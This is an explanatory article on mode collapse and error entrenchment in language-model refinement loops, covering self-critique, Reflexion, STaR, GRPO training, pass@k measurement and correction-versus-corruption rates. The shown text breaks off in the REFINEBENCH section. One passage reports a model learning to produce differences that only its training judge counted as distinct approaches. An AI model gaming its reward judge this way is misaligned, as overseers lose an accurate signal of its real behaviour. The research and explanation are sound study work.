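# Mode collapse and overfitting to past errors when language models refine their own reasoning

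## How a language model refines its own reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, and they can then have it answer questions, write code or work through a mathematics problem. Since about 2022 they have also had models improve on their own answers. In this process, called a refinement loop, the model attempts a problem, the attempt is judged, and both the attempt and the judgement shape what the model produces next. Developers now rely heavily on refinement loops to teach models to reason. According to one argument, however, repetition may narrow the range of reasoning a model produces (mode collapse) and make its old mistakes more likely to recur (overfitting to past errors).

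### Why two attempts at one problem differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, a single different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

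So the same question, put to the same model ten times, can bring ten different pieces of reasoning and several different answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The correct sum is 77. Imagine a small model that reaches 77 in half of its attempts. In another 30% it takes 9 for a prime and gets 86, and in the remaining 20% it starts the list at 1 and gets 78. Those shares summarise the model's policy for this problem, the policy being the probability distribution over everything the model might write in reply. (The full policy is far larger, since there are many ways to write out a route to 77.)

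### One loop, step by step

Suppose the model has just produced one of its wrong answers. A loop would run as follows.

1. Attempt: the model lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and adds them up to 86.
2. Judgement: prompted to look for mistakes, the same model writes that 9 is 3 times 3 and so is not a prime.
3. Revision: the model reads the question again, along with its attempt and the criticism, drops the 9 and arrives at 77.
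4. Repeat: the new attempt goes back for judgement. The loop ends when the judgement finds nothing to mend, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The judgement could instead have come from a three-line program that holds the correct answer, compares 86 with 77 and returns "wrong". That verdict is reliable, but it contains no information about the 9. The model's own criticism points to the faulty step, but it may be mistaken.

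### What carries over from round to round

In this example, only text carries over from the first attempt to the second. The model's context, the text it reads before it writes, is longer the second time. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change. If someone asks the model the same question without the earlier exchange, it will again answer 86 about 30% of the time.

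Other loops change the model's weights. Developers collect attempts and judgements and train the model on them, which changes its behaviour on this problem and on others. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that goes through both kinds of loop. Given a bug report, the agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the patch. None of this outlasts the task unless the system saves it in a memory. Later, the developers fine-tune the model on the successful and failed runs, so the content of those runs affects every task the agent takes on afterwards.

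### Where the judgement comes from

The model can criticise its own attempt, as it did with the 9. This is the simplest form of self-feedback, and it requires only another prompt.

Agreement among attempts also serves as a judgement. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models answer each question 40 times and took the most common final answer, a procedure now usually called majority voting. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, accuracy on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K test rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They reasoned that sound arguments for a problem may differ but still reach the same answer, while faulty ones lead to many different answers. Ten attempts at the prime sum would give, on average, five answers of 77, three of 86 and two of 78. With those counts, 77 wins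 the vote even though half of the attempts are wrong. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It becomes part of a refinement loop when the model receives the winning answer back, for instance as a training target.

Finally, the judgement can come from a checker, which is a source outside the model, such as an answer key, a test suite that runs the model's code, or a program that verifies each line of a formal proof. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the sources of judgement from strongest to weakest, with formal verifiers first and a model's unaided assessment of itself last. They observe that researchers have demonstrated more improvement with the stronger sources.

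### Three early loops

Chen and colleagues trace the now standard cycle of generating, criticising and revising to two papers from 2023. One of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), gave a single model three roles, each with its own prompt. The first prompt asked for an initial attempt. The second asked for feedback and included examples of criticism that identified the exact phrase at fault and proposed a concrete change. The third asked for a revision. The cycle ran for up to four rounds, and each revision prompt included all earlier attempts and feedback, which was meant to help the model avoid repeating its mistakes.

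The method helped most on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. In dialogue, GPT-4's refined replies had a preference score of 74.6%, against 25.4% for its first attempts. On a task that required a sentence to include up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45. Scores in mathematics barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback step, which seldom found an error. They measured gains of more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong.

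The other paper, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), added a memory. An "actor" attempts a task, an "evaluator" scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short reflection in plain language on what went wrong and what to try instead. The system usually keeps only the latest one to three reflections and places them in the context for the next trial. The evaluator varied with the task. For question answering, it compared the answer with the known one. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, it was either a language model or a simple rule, such as flagging a run in which the agent had repeated one action to no effect. For programming, it used tests that the model wrote itself.

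In the household simulator, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. Many of the failures without reflection began when the agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up, then continued with a long string of useless moves. A written note about the mistake was often enough to prevent it on the next trial. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues also compared carrying forward the latest attempt alone with carrying forward the attempt plus a written reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised the score by a further eight percentage points.

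STaR, which is older than both, changes the weights. It uses supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take questions paired with desired responses and adjust the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. In Lambert's example, a model that has only had its initial training might follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, as a list of questions would. After fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

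People or a stronger model usually supply those responses. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model supply its own. They started with a large set of problems with known answers and about ten examples of written-out reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every problem. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the resulting model to attempt the problems again, repeating the process until accuracy stopped rising. They restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting from repeatedly training one copy. They filtered the reasoning only by its final answer, assuming that reasoning that reaches the correct answer is generally better than reasoning that does not.

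The model would learn nothing from problems it always failed under such a procedure, so the researchers showed it the correct answers to these problems as hints and asked for reasoning that led to them. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hints removed. With this step, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round. After 16 rounds, the model reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without working. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a six-billion-parameter model improved from 36.6% to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

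### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

STaR discards wrong attempts, but reinforcement learning also uses them, lowering the probability of what failed while raising the probability of what worked. When the score comes from a checker, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods took their scores from a separate "reward model" trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced this model with a function that tests whether the answer is correct.

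Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the most influential method for using such scores to update a model's weights. It has three steps.

1. Sample a group of attempts at one question from the current policy.
2. Score each attempt, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Raise the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average, and lower that of the attempts below it.

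The size of each push depends on the attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Say a weaker model makes 16 attempts at the prime sum and four of them reach 77. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 of the 16 had been correct, the figures would be +0.58 and −1.73. A correct attempt is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct attempts are rare. If all 16 attempts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

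When the score depends only on the final answer, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a needless detour in a successful solution as much as the step that solved the problem. A cap on how much the training step gains from changing a token's probability and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep any one update from going too far. Lambert notes that many teams have since dropped the penalty to give the model more room to explore.

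Comparing each attempt with the others in its group also saves a lot of computing. The standard algorithm before GRPO trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead. The procedure is a loop because the updated policy generates the next group. *DeepSeekMath* reports a test of how much this matters, using plain fine-tuning on correct attempts. Sampling new attempts from the current model during training gave clearly better results than sampling them once from the starting model, and the difference appeared late in training, when the two models had diverged.

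*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published a year later, is the best-known demonstration. The researchers used GRPO to train a model on mathematics, programming and logic without any prior supervised fine-tuning. The reward came from fixed rules that checked the answer and format of each response. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Over the run, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting among the trained model's attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model went back over its own steps more often, although nobody had given it examples of doing so.

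### Why developers want such loops

That run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. By comparison, the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on human comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. People who can judge difficult mathematics or code are scarce and expensive, whereas a model can keep producing attempts as long as there is money for computing, and a checker scores them in moments. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that checkable rewards remove the cost of collecting human preference data and the subjectivity of those preferences.

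Researchers have reasons besides cost to let a model refine its own reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model trained to copy human solutions can do no better than those solutions allow. The team skipped fine-tuning on human examples because they suspected it would keep the model from finding other ways to solve problems. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that as a model nears or passes human ability in a field, people can give it less and less useful feedback, so further progress has to draw on another source of judgement.

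## Mode collapse, overfitting to past errors, and the argument that links them

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and some generators trained on varied pictures produced only a few kinds. For a language model that refines its reasoning, the distribution is the model's policy. Mode collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on a few answers or lines of reasoning and loses others that were useful.

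Mode collapse is hard to detect from single outputs. Training concentrates the policy on outputs that score well, so a collapsed policy's outputs look good when graded one at a time, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out. The average reward also rises. The collapse shows only in properties of a set of outputs, such as their variety or the range of tasks they cover, and standard training measurements leave those out.

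### Tokens, answers and strategies

A model can lose variety in its choice of tokens, its final answers or its strategies. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews methods in which a model acts as its own teacher, and objects that papers often treat collapse at different levels as the same thing. A model can lose variety at one level and keep it at another, so each level needs its own measure.

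For tokens, the usual measure is entropy. If p stands for the probability of a token at a given step, the entropy of that step is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a step with two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses to each question and averaged the entropy over all their steps.

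The same formula works for final answers, with the share of attempts that reach each answer in place of the token probabilities. The prime-sum model, with its shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, has an answer entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. If training moved the shares to 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy would drop to 0.11. Counting the distinct answers in a fixed number of attempts is simpler but coarser, since a large sample would still contain all three after that change. Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. In one model that Wu and colleagues tested, RLVR raised token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 and lowered answer entropy from 1.30 to 0.66.

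Solutions with the same answer may use different approaches. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) define this difference in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. Under their definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, for example), set the problem up differently, or look at it from a different viewpoint. People can apply this definition fairly consistently. Two annotators independently labelled each of 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. To cover more problems, the researchers had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. Its judgements matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs. Their measure, cov@N, is the expected number of groups among N correct solutions from a model.

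Sorting solutions this way takes a capable judge and a lot of compute. Researchers more often use pass@k to measure whether the model has lost any solutions through narrowing.

### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

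pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of problems, one computes this for each problem and takes the average.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They show three problems that Codex solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, 100 attempts would almost certainly solve the second problem and would have a 39% chance of solving the third. On the full test of 164 programming problems, one version of Codex solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% within 100. Variety also matters more as k grows. One of their smaller models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, where its attempts differed more from one another.

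Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c attempts that are correct. The estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Say a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. It is tempting to put the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the first formula, which gives 0.67, but that shortcut comes out too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k.

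*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that both formulas assume independent attempts at the same prompt. Attempts within a refinement loop are not independent, because the model reads earlier ones before it writes the next. Measuring how a loop has changed a policy therefore requires fresh attempts from before and after the loop, with nothing carried over in the context.

### A model that improves and narrows at once

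Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and training changes a model's chances of solving them as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
| Average pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average pass@16 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

The model has improved by pass@1. But the old model does better with just two attempts per problem, and with 16 it solves both problems almost every time. The new model has only a 15% chance of solving B in 16 attempts, and it would need about 355 to match the old model's chance with 16.

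The example needs at least two problems because, on a single problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k for every k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) calls reporting pass@k in that case pointless, since it can be calculated from pass@1. Across several problems, the model with the higher average can change as k grows, because a gain on an easy problem soon makes little difference to average pass@k while a loss on a hard one still lowers it.

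Wu and colleagues found such a crossing on a puzzle task called leg_counting. ProRL, a small model trained at length with RLVR, solved 28% of the puzzles in one attempt, while its starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. Scores from so many attempts call for some caution. Wu and colleagues note that a test may check the final answer but not the reasoning, so even rare false passes can affect the score when a model makes thousands of attempts.

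### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the prime-sum model starts answering 77 every time. Its answer entropy falls to zero, but this is not mode collapse, because the model has lost only the wrong answers 86 and 78. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) makes the same distinction for 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, separating the diversity lost by removing incorrect outputs from the diversity lost by narrowing among correct ones. The proportions depended on the task, so a fall in entropy does not by itself show how much useful diversity a model has lost.

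A model that could prove a theorem by five equally good methods might come to use only one. It would still prove the theorem every time, and its pass@k on that theorem would not change. This is mode collapse at the level of strategies if the other four methods were useful, perhaps for a related problem on which the remaining method fails. Lee and colleagues found evidence that variety of approach is useful. They compared sets of candidate solutions that had the same size and expected quality but covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches gave better results on three models, whether the researchers took a majority vote, picked the best candidate or counted a problem as solved if any candidate was correct. However, when they trained a model to look for several approaches, accuracy rose mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives successfully.

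They also observed the loss of strategies directly. After GRPO training, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 15.2% to 27.8%, and its pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%. On a separate set of problems that allow several strategies, the expected number of strategies among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Pass@k can therefore rise while strategies disappear. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar gap in four frontier models, which answered most problems correctly but found far fewer distinct strategies than people did, especially in geometry and number theory. That comparison does not establish that refinement caused the gap.

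A third model might word its solutions in many ways but always follow the same strategy. If it once had other useful strategies, this too is mode collapse, and measures based on wording can miss it. Lee and colleagues tested two common measures, which compare solutions by shared word pairs or by a numerical representation of their meaning. Small changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, made two solutions with the same approach look less similar than two with different approaches.

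Training a model to vary its wording therefore does not necessarily preserve its range of strategies. Lee and colleagues tested DIVER, a training method that rewards variety in text or in equations. It maintained that variety, but the models still ended with fewer approaches than they had before training. About 81% of the gain in textual variety came from greater differences between solutions that shared an approach. They then rewarded distinct approaches directly, with a Qwen model as the judge. In one run, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The model had learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted as distinct approaches.

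### Model collapse

Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse, despite the similar name. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. In early model collapse, the model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late model collapse, its distribution barely resembles the original and often has much less variance.

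The main cause is the limited size of each sample. Suppose one solution in 1,000 uses an unusual but valid method, and the next model learns from 500 solutions. There is a 61% chance that none of them uses the method. If none does, a model that reproduces its training data exactly will never use it, and neither will any later generation. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised setting the process must end with a single output repeated forever. They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from its predecessors. Its performance got worse over the generations, though only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data. Later researchers have disputed how far the result applies in practice.

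In model collapse, rare outputs disappear because the sample happens to miss them, and nothing scores the outputs. Reinforcement learning narrows a policy through scores, and can do so within a single training run. Robert and Qader separate the two mechanisms on these grounds. Model collapse can also add outputs to the distribution. Later generations of OPT-125m wrote text that the original model would never have produced. A model trained in a loop on samples of its own approved reasoning may suffer from both processes.

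Researchers do not use the term "model collapse" consistently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. One of them, the disappearance or blurring of modes, is what others call mode collapse. Two more are the disappearance of rare data and shrinking variance. Another definition counts any increase in a model's error on real data as model collapse.

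### Overfitting to past errors

A model overfits to past errors when making a mistake raises its chance of repeating it. This can happen through the context or the weights.

The model reads a failed attempt in its context and repeats the mistake. The prime-sum model counts 9 as a prime, reads its own working and counts 9 again. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related effect called self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors lead to further errors in long tasks made up of many small steps. The model worked correctly for longer when the researchers limited its context to the most recent turns, so that it saw fewer of its own failures. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size but absent in models that reason at length before answering. Clearing the context ends an effect of this kind because the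 weights have not changed.

Training on a mistake changes the model's weights, which makes the mistake more likely even in a fresh context. If developers train the model on reasoning that treats 9 as a prime, it becomes more likely to answer 86 when someone asks the question for the first time. It may also count 9 as a prime in other problems. The effect lasts until further training reverses it.

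In ordinary overfitting, a model learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, and this can happen even when all the examples are correct. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (2025) reports it in refinement loops, where models improved at the reasoning they trained on but tended to memorise the training data and lost some of their general reasoning ability. Overfitting to past errors is different because the model learns a mistake, which may carry over to new problems.

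The effect of a failed attempt in the context looks much like anchoring, a human bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which information keeps influencing people's judgement even after they learn that it is wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Contextual Drag*. Overfitting to past errors is narrower, however, because it requires an earlier failed attempt, whereas an anchor can be any figure or suggestion. Entrenchment in the weights has no counterpart in anchoring, since it persists even when the context contains nothing misleading.

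A model may also repeat a mistake because a user has endorsed it, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. A researcher can rule out this cause by running the loop without a user's opinion.

### When the problem is simply hard

Models most often repeat a mistake because the problem is hard. Our prime-sum model answers 86 in 30% of fresh attempts. If it also answers 86 in 30% of attempts made after reading an earlier attempt that gave 86, the earlier attempt has had no effect. A rate of 55% would mean that reading the failed attempt made the model 25 percentage points more likely to repeat the answer, while a rate of 10% would mean that reading it helped the model avoid the mistake.

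To detect overfitting to past errors, one compares a fresh attempt at a problem with an attempt made after an error on the same problem. Comparing average accuracy before and after failure can mislead. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, so that its average is 50%. If it retries only its failures, and each retry is independent of the earlier attempt, its accuracy falls to 18% without any overfitting, because nine in ten of the failures come from the hard problem.

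Cheng and colleagues avoid this trap by having each model solve the same problems both with no earlier attempt in the context and with one or two incorrect drafts, which the model had to verify before writing a new solution. They used only problems on which strong open models had produced at least two correct and two incorrect responses, and sampled 16 solutions per problem in each condition. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 65% with no draft in the context and 41% after one incorrect draft. The drafts came from the three best open models on each task, so the comparison measures the effect of incorrect drafts in general, many of them written by other models.

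Lower accuracy after reading an incorrect draft might mean that the model repeated the draft's error or that the draft distracted it into a different one. To distinguish these, Cheng and colleagues used a number puzzle whose solutions they could represent as trees, and measured how many changes it took to turn one solution into another. Solutions that a model wrote after reading an incorrect draft were structurally closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch.

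Researchers can apply the same logic to the weights by asking the question in a fresh context before and after training and counting how often the particular mistake occurs. To attribute an increase to the mistake itself, they also need a comparison model trained in the same way but without the faulty examples.

### One effect without the other

Mode collapse can occur without strengthening errors. A model that drops four good proof methods and keeps a fifth makes no more mistakes than before. In Lee and colleagues' GRPO experiment, accuracy rose as the model stopped using some approaches.

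Errors can also become more common without mode collapse. A failed attempt in the context may lead the model to repeat the mistake, even though its weights are unchanged and its answers to a fresh question are as varied as before. Training can also make errors more common while making the policy's answers more varied. If a model gives the right answer in 80% of attempts and each of two wrong answers in 10%, and training changes the shares to 40%, 30% and 30%, each mistake becomes three times as common, while answer entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.09 nats.

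Papers on self-improvement also often separate mode collapse from overfitting to past errors. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes two independent limits: unreliable self-evaluation, in which flawed reflection reinforces incorrect beliefs, and the loss of diversity from training on generated data. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu list self-confirming loops and diversity collapse as separate failures.

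Mode collapse and overfitting to past errors can also occur together, when a policy concentrates on a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after RLVR and grouped them by final answer. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions the original models almost never solved. On harder questions, the trained models often settled on an incorrect answer, which made correct answers even rarer.

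### The argument in five premises

The argument that refinement loops lead to both effects runs as follows.

1. Self-feedback shares the errors of the work it judges. A model that takes 9 for a prime when solving a problem is likely to do so again when checking the solution.
2. Failed attempts in the context draw later attempts toward them.
3. Training on approved reasoning favours paths that are already likely, since those paths supply most of the approved examples.
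4. When the model does the approving, its common errors gain probability along with its common successes.
5. Nothing inside the loop restores what earlier rounds have lost.

Conclusion: repeating a refinement loop narrows the range of reasoning a model produces and makes its earlier mistakes more likely to recur.

A loop that only carries text forward depends on premises 1 and 2, and at most it repeats errors until someone clears the context. Premises 3 and 4 apply only to loops that change the weights. Premise 3 leads to mode collapse, and premise 4, which relies on premise 1, leads to entrenched errors.

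Replacing self-feedback with a reliable checker would remove the grounds for premises 1 and 4, but not for premise 3. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GRPO rewarded correct answers and the models still lost approaches. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that narrowing follows from the goal of maximising expected reward, so even a perfect checker would not prevent it. Premise 2 may also still hold, because a model that knows an attempt was wrong still has the attempt in its context.

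Premise 5 is the reason to expect the damage to grow with repetition. If a later round could restore a lost strategy or correct an entrenched mistake, a loop might narrow for a while and then recover, so ten rounds would not necessarily be worse than two.

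## First premise: a model's feedback on its own work shares the errors of that work

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems, and two judges check its answers. The first misjudges one in ten of the correct answers and one in ten of the incorrect ones, so it rejects nine correct answers and accepts one incorrect answer. The second accepts everything. Both judges give the right verdict on 90 answers, but the first catches nine of the model's ten errors and the second catches none, because its mistakes fall on exactly the problems the model got wrong.

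According to the first premise, a model that judges its own work resembles the second judge. Its judging errors are correlated with its solving errors, so it is most likely to misjudge an attempt that is wrong. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) uses the term "blind-spot rate" for the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. The rate is 10% for the first judge and 100% for the second. A loop removes only the errors its judge can detect, because it treats undetected errors the same way as correct answers.

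The same weights produce the attempt and the judgement, so a false belief can affect both. A model that misreads a programming task may write a faulty function and then, because of the same misreading, write tests that the function passes. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that CodeT, a method that ranks programs by how well they agree with model-written tests, assumes that errors in the programs and tests are uncorrelated.

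A high blind-spot rate alone does not prove the premise, because the judge may miss other models' errors just as often. The evidence has to include a comparison, such as the same judge's blind-spot rate on another model's errors.

### Correction and corruption

Accuracy before and after a revision hides two opposite changes. Some wrong answers become right and some right answers become wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measures them separately. Let a be the accuracy before the revision, c the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that the revision puts right) and g the corruption rate (the share of right answers that it spoils). The accuracy afterwards is

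a(1 − g) + (1 − a)c

The round helps only if the corrections outnumber the corruptions, that is, if

c ÷ g > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is 3 when accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. At 95% accuracy, a revision that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong lowers accuracy, even if it corrects every wrong answer.

If c and g stay the same in every round, accuracy tends toward c ÷ (c + g), wherever it started. With c = 0.2 and g = 0.1, that limit is 0.67.

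| Rounds of revision | Accuracy, starting at 0.40 | Accuracy, starting at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The same loop improves the weaker model and harms the stronger one. Even after accuracy levels off, each round changes about seven answers in 100 from right to wrong and about seven others from wrong to right.

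The premise mainly concerns c. If a model revises only the answers it judges wrong, c is the share of wrong answers it flags multiplied by the share of those it fixes, and g is the share of right answers it flags multiplied by the share of those it spoils. Suppose a model flags 60% of its wrong answers and fixes half of them, and flags 10% of its right answers and spoils 40% of those. Then c is 0.30, g is 0.04, and a round of revision raises accuracy from 80% to 82.8%. If the feedback shares more of the work's errors, so that the model flags only 20% of its wrong answers, c drops to 0.10 and a round lowers accuracy from 80% to 78.8%.

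Shared errors do not reduce accuracy by themselves. A model that approves all of its own answers has c = 0 and g = 0, so its loop changes nothing. Accuracy falls only if the model also rejects some of its correct answers.

### What the account assumes

The equation for a single round is exact because it only counts answers. The limit assumes that the rates stay constant from round to round and that the result of a revision depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on how the model reached it.

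Both are approximations at best. Models probably correct their easy mistakes first, which would leave the harder ones for later rounds and lower c. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less able to recognise correct answers that remained in the loop, which would raise g. Contextual drag, the subject of the second premise, can also change the rates, since each revision adds text for the next one to read. Still, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a formula of the same form to predict the accuracy of later rounds from a single round. Their predictions closely matched the measured curves for a range of models and datasets.

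A model's rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones are not fixed. Reitich had two small models each solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solutions, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral, reading Llama's solutions, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates also varied with the depth of the arithmetic, so an average over one set of problems can mislead when applied to a set with a different mix of depths.

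### Self-correction with and without the answers

The best-known negative result comes from a 2024 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had GPT-4 answer 200 GSM8K problems, then review and revise its answers. The number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. When they instead used the known answers to decide which attempts GPT-4 should revise, the number rose from 191 to 195.

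Reitich can infer from these totals only that, without the key, GPT-4 spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and corrected between zero and all nine of the wrong ones. With the key, it left right answers alone, so its gain of four came from correcting four of the nine wrong ones. GPT-4 could therefore fix some of its mistakes, but without the key it spoiled more answers than it corrected. The comparison somewhat overstates the key's value, because the key would help even a model that merely tried again at random.

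Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measured the correction and corruption rates of newer models on two mathematics tests and a test of everyday reasoning. Models with corruption rates below about 0.5% maintained or improved their accuracy, while those with higher rates lost accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 and several others lost accuracy. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it cut its corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A larger gain would have required a higher correction rate.

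Some of these gains and losses may have nothing to do with reasoning. Researchers usually grade answers with a program that searches the model's text for a final answer and marks the response wrong if it finds none. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated score changes caused by this failure from those caused by a change between two readable answers. On the same model and task, revision appeared harmful under one prompt because the revised text often ran out of space before stating an answer, and helpful under another because the failures mostly affected the first attempt. Changes between readable answers had a small effect under both prompts.

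For models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, that effect was close to zero. It was exactly zero in all five tests of two much larger models, although the apparent gain reached 27.5 points in one of them. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed their answers far more often, and frequently for the worse. These results fit the premise in its mildest form, since most of the models confirmed what they had already written. They also make older before-and-after figures hard to interpret unless someone checked how often the grading program failed to find an answer.

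### Finding an error and fixing it

A refinement loop can fail because the model does not notice an error or because it notices the error but cannot repair it, and only the first kind of failure supports the premise.

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested self-refinement and guided refinement on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. In self-refinement, a model could revise its answer over five turns with no feedback. In guided refinement, it received the criteria that its last answer had failed. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

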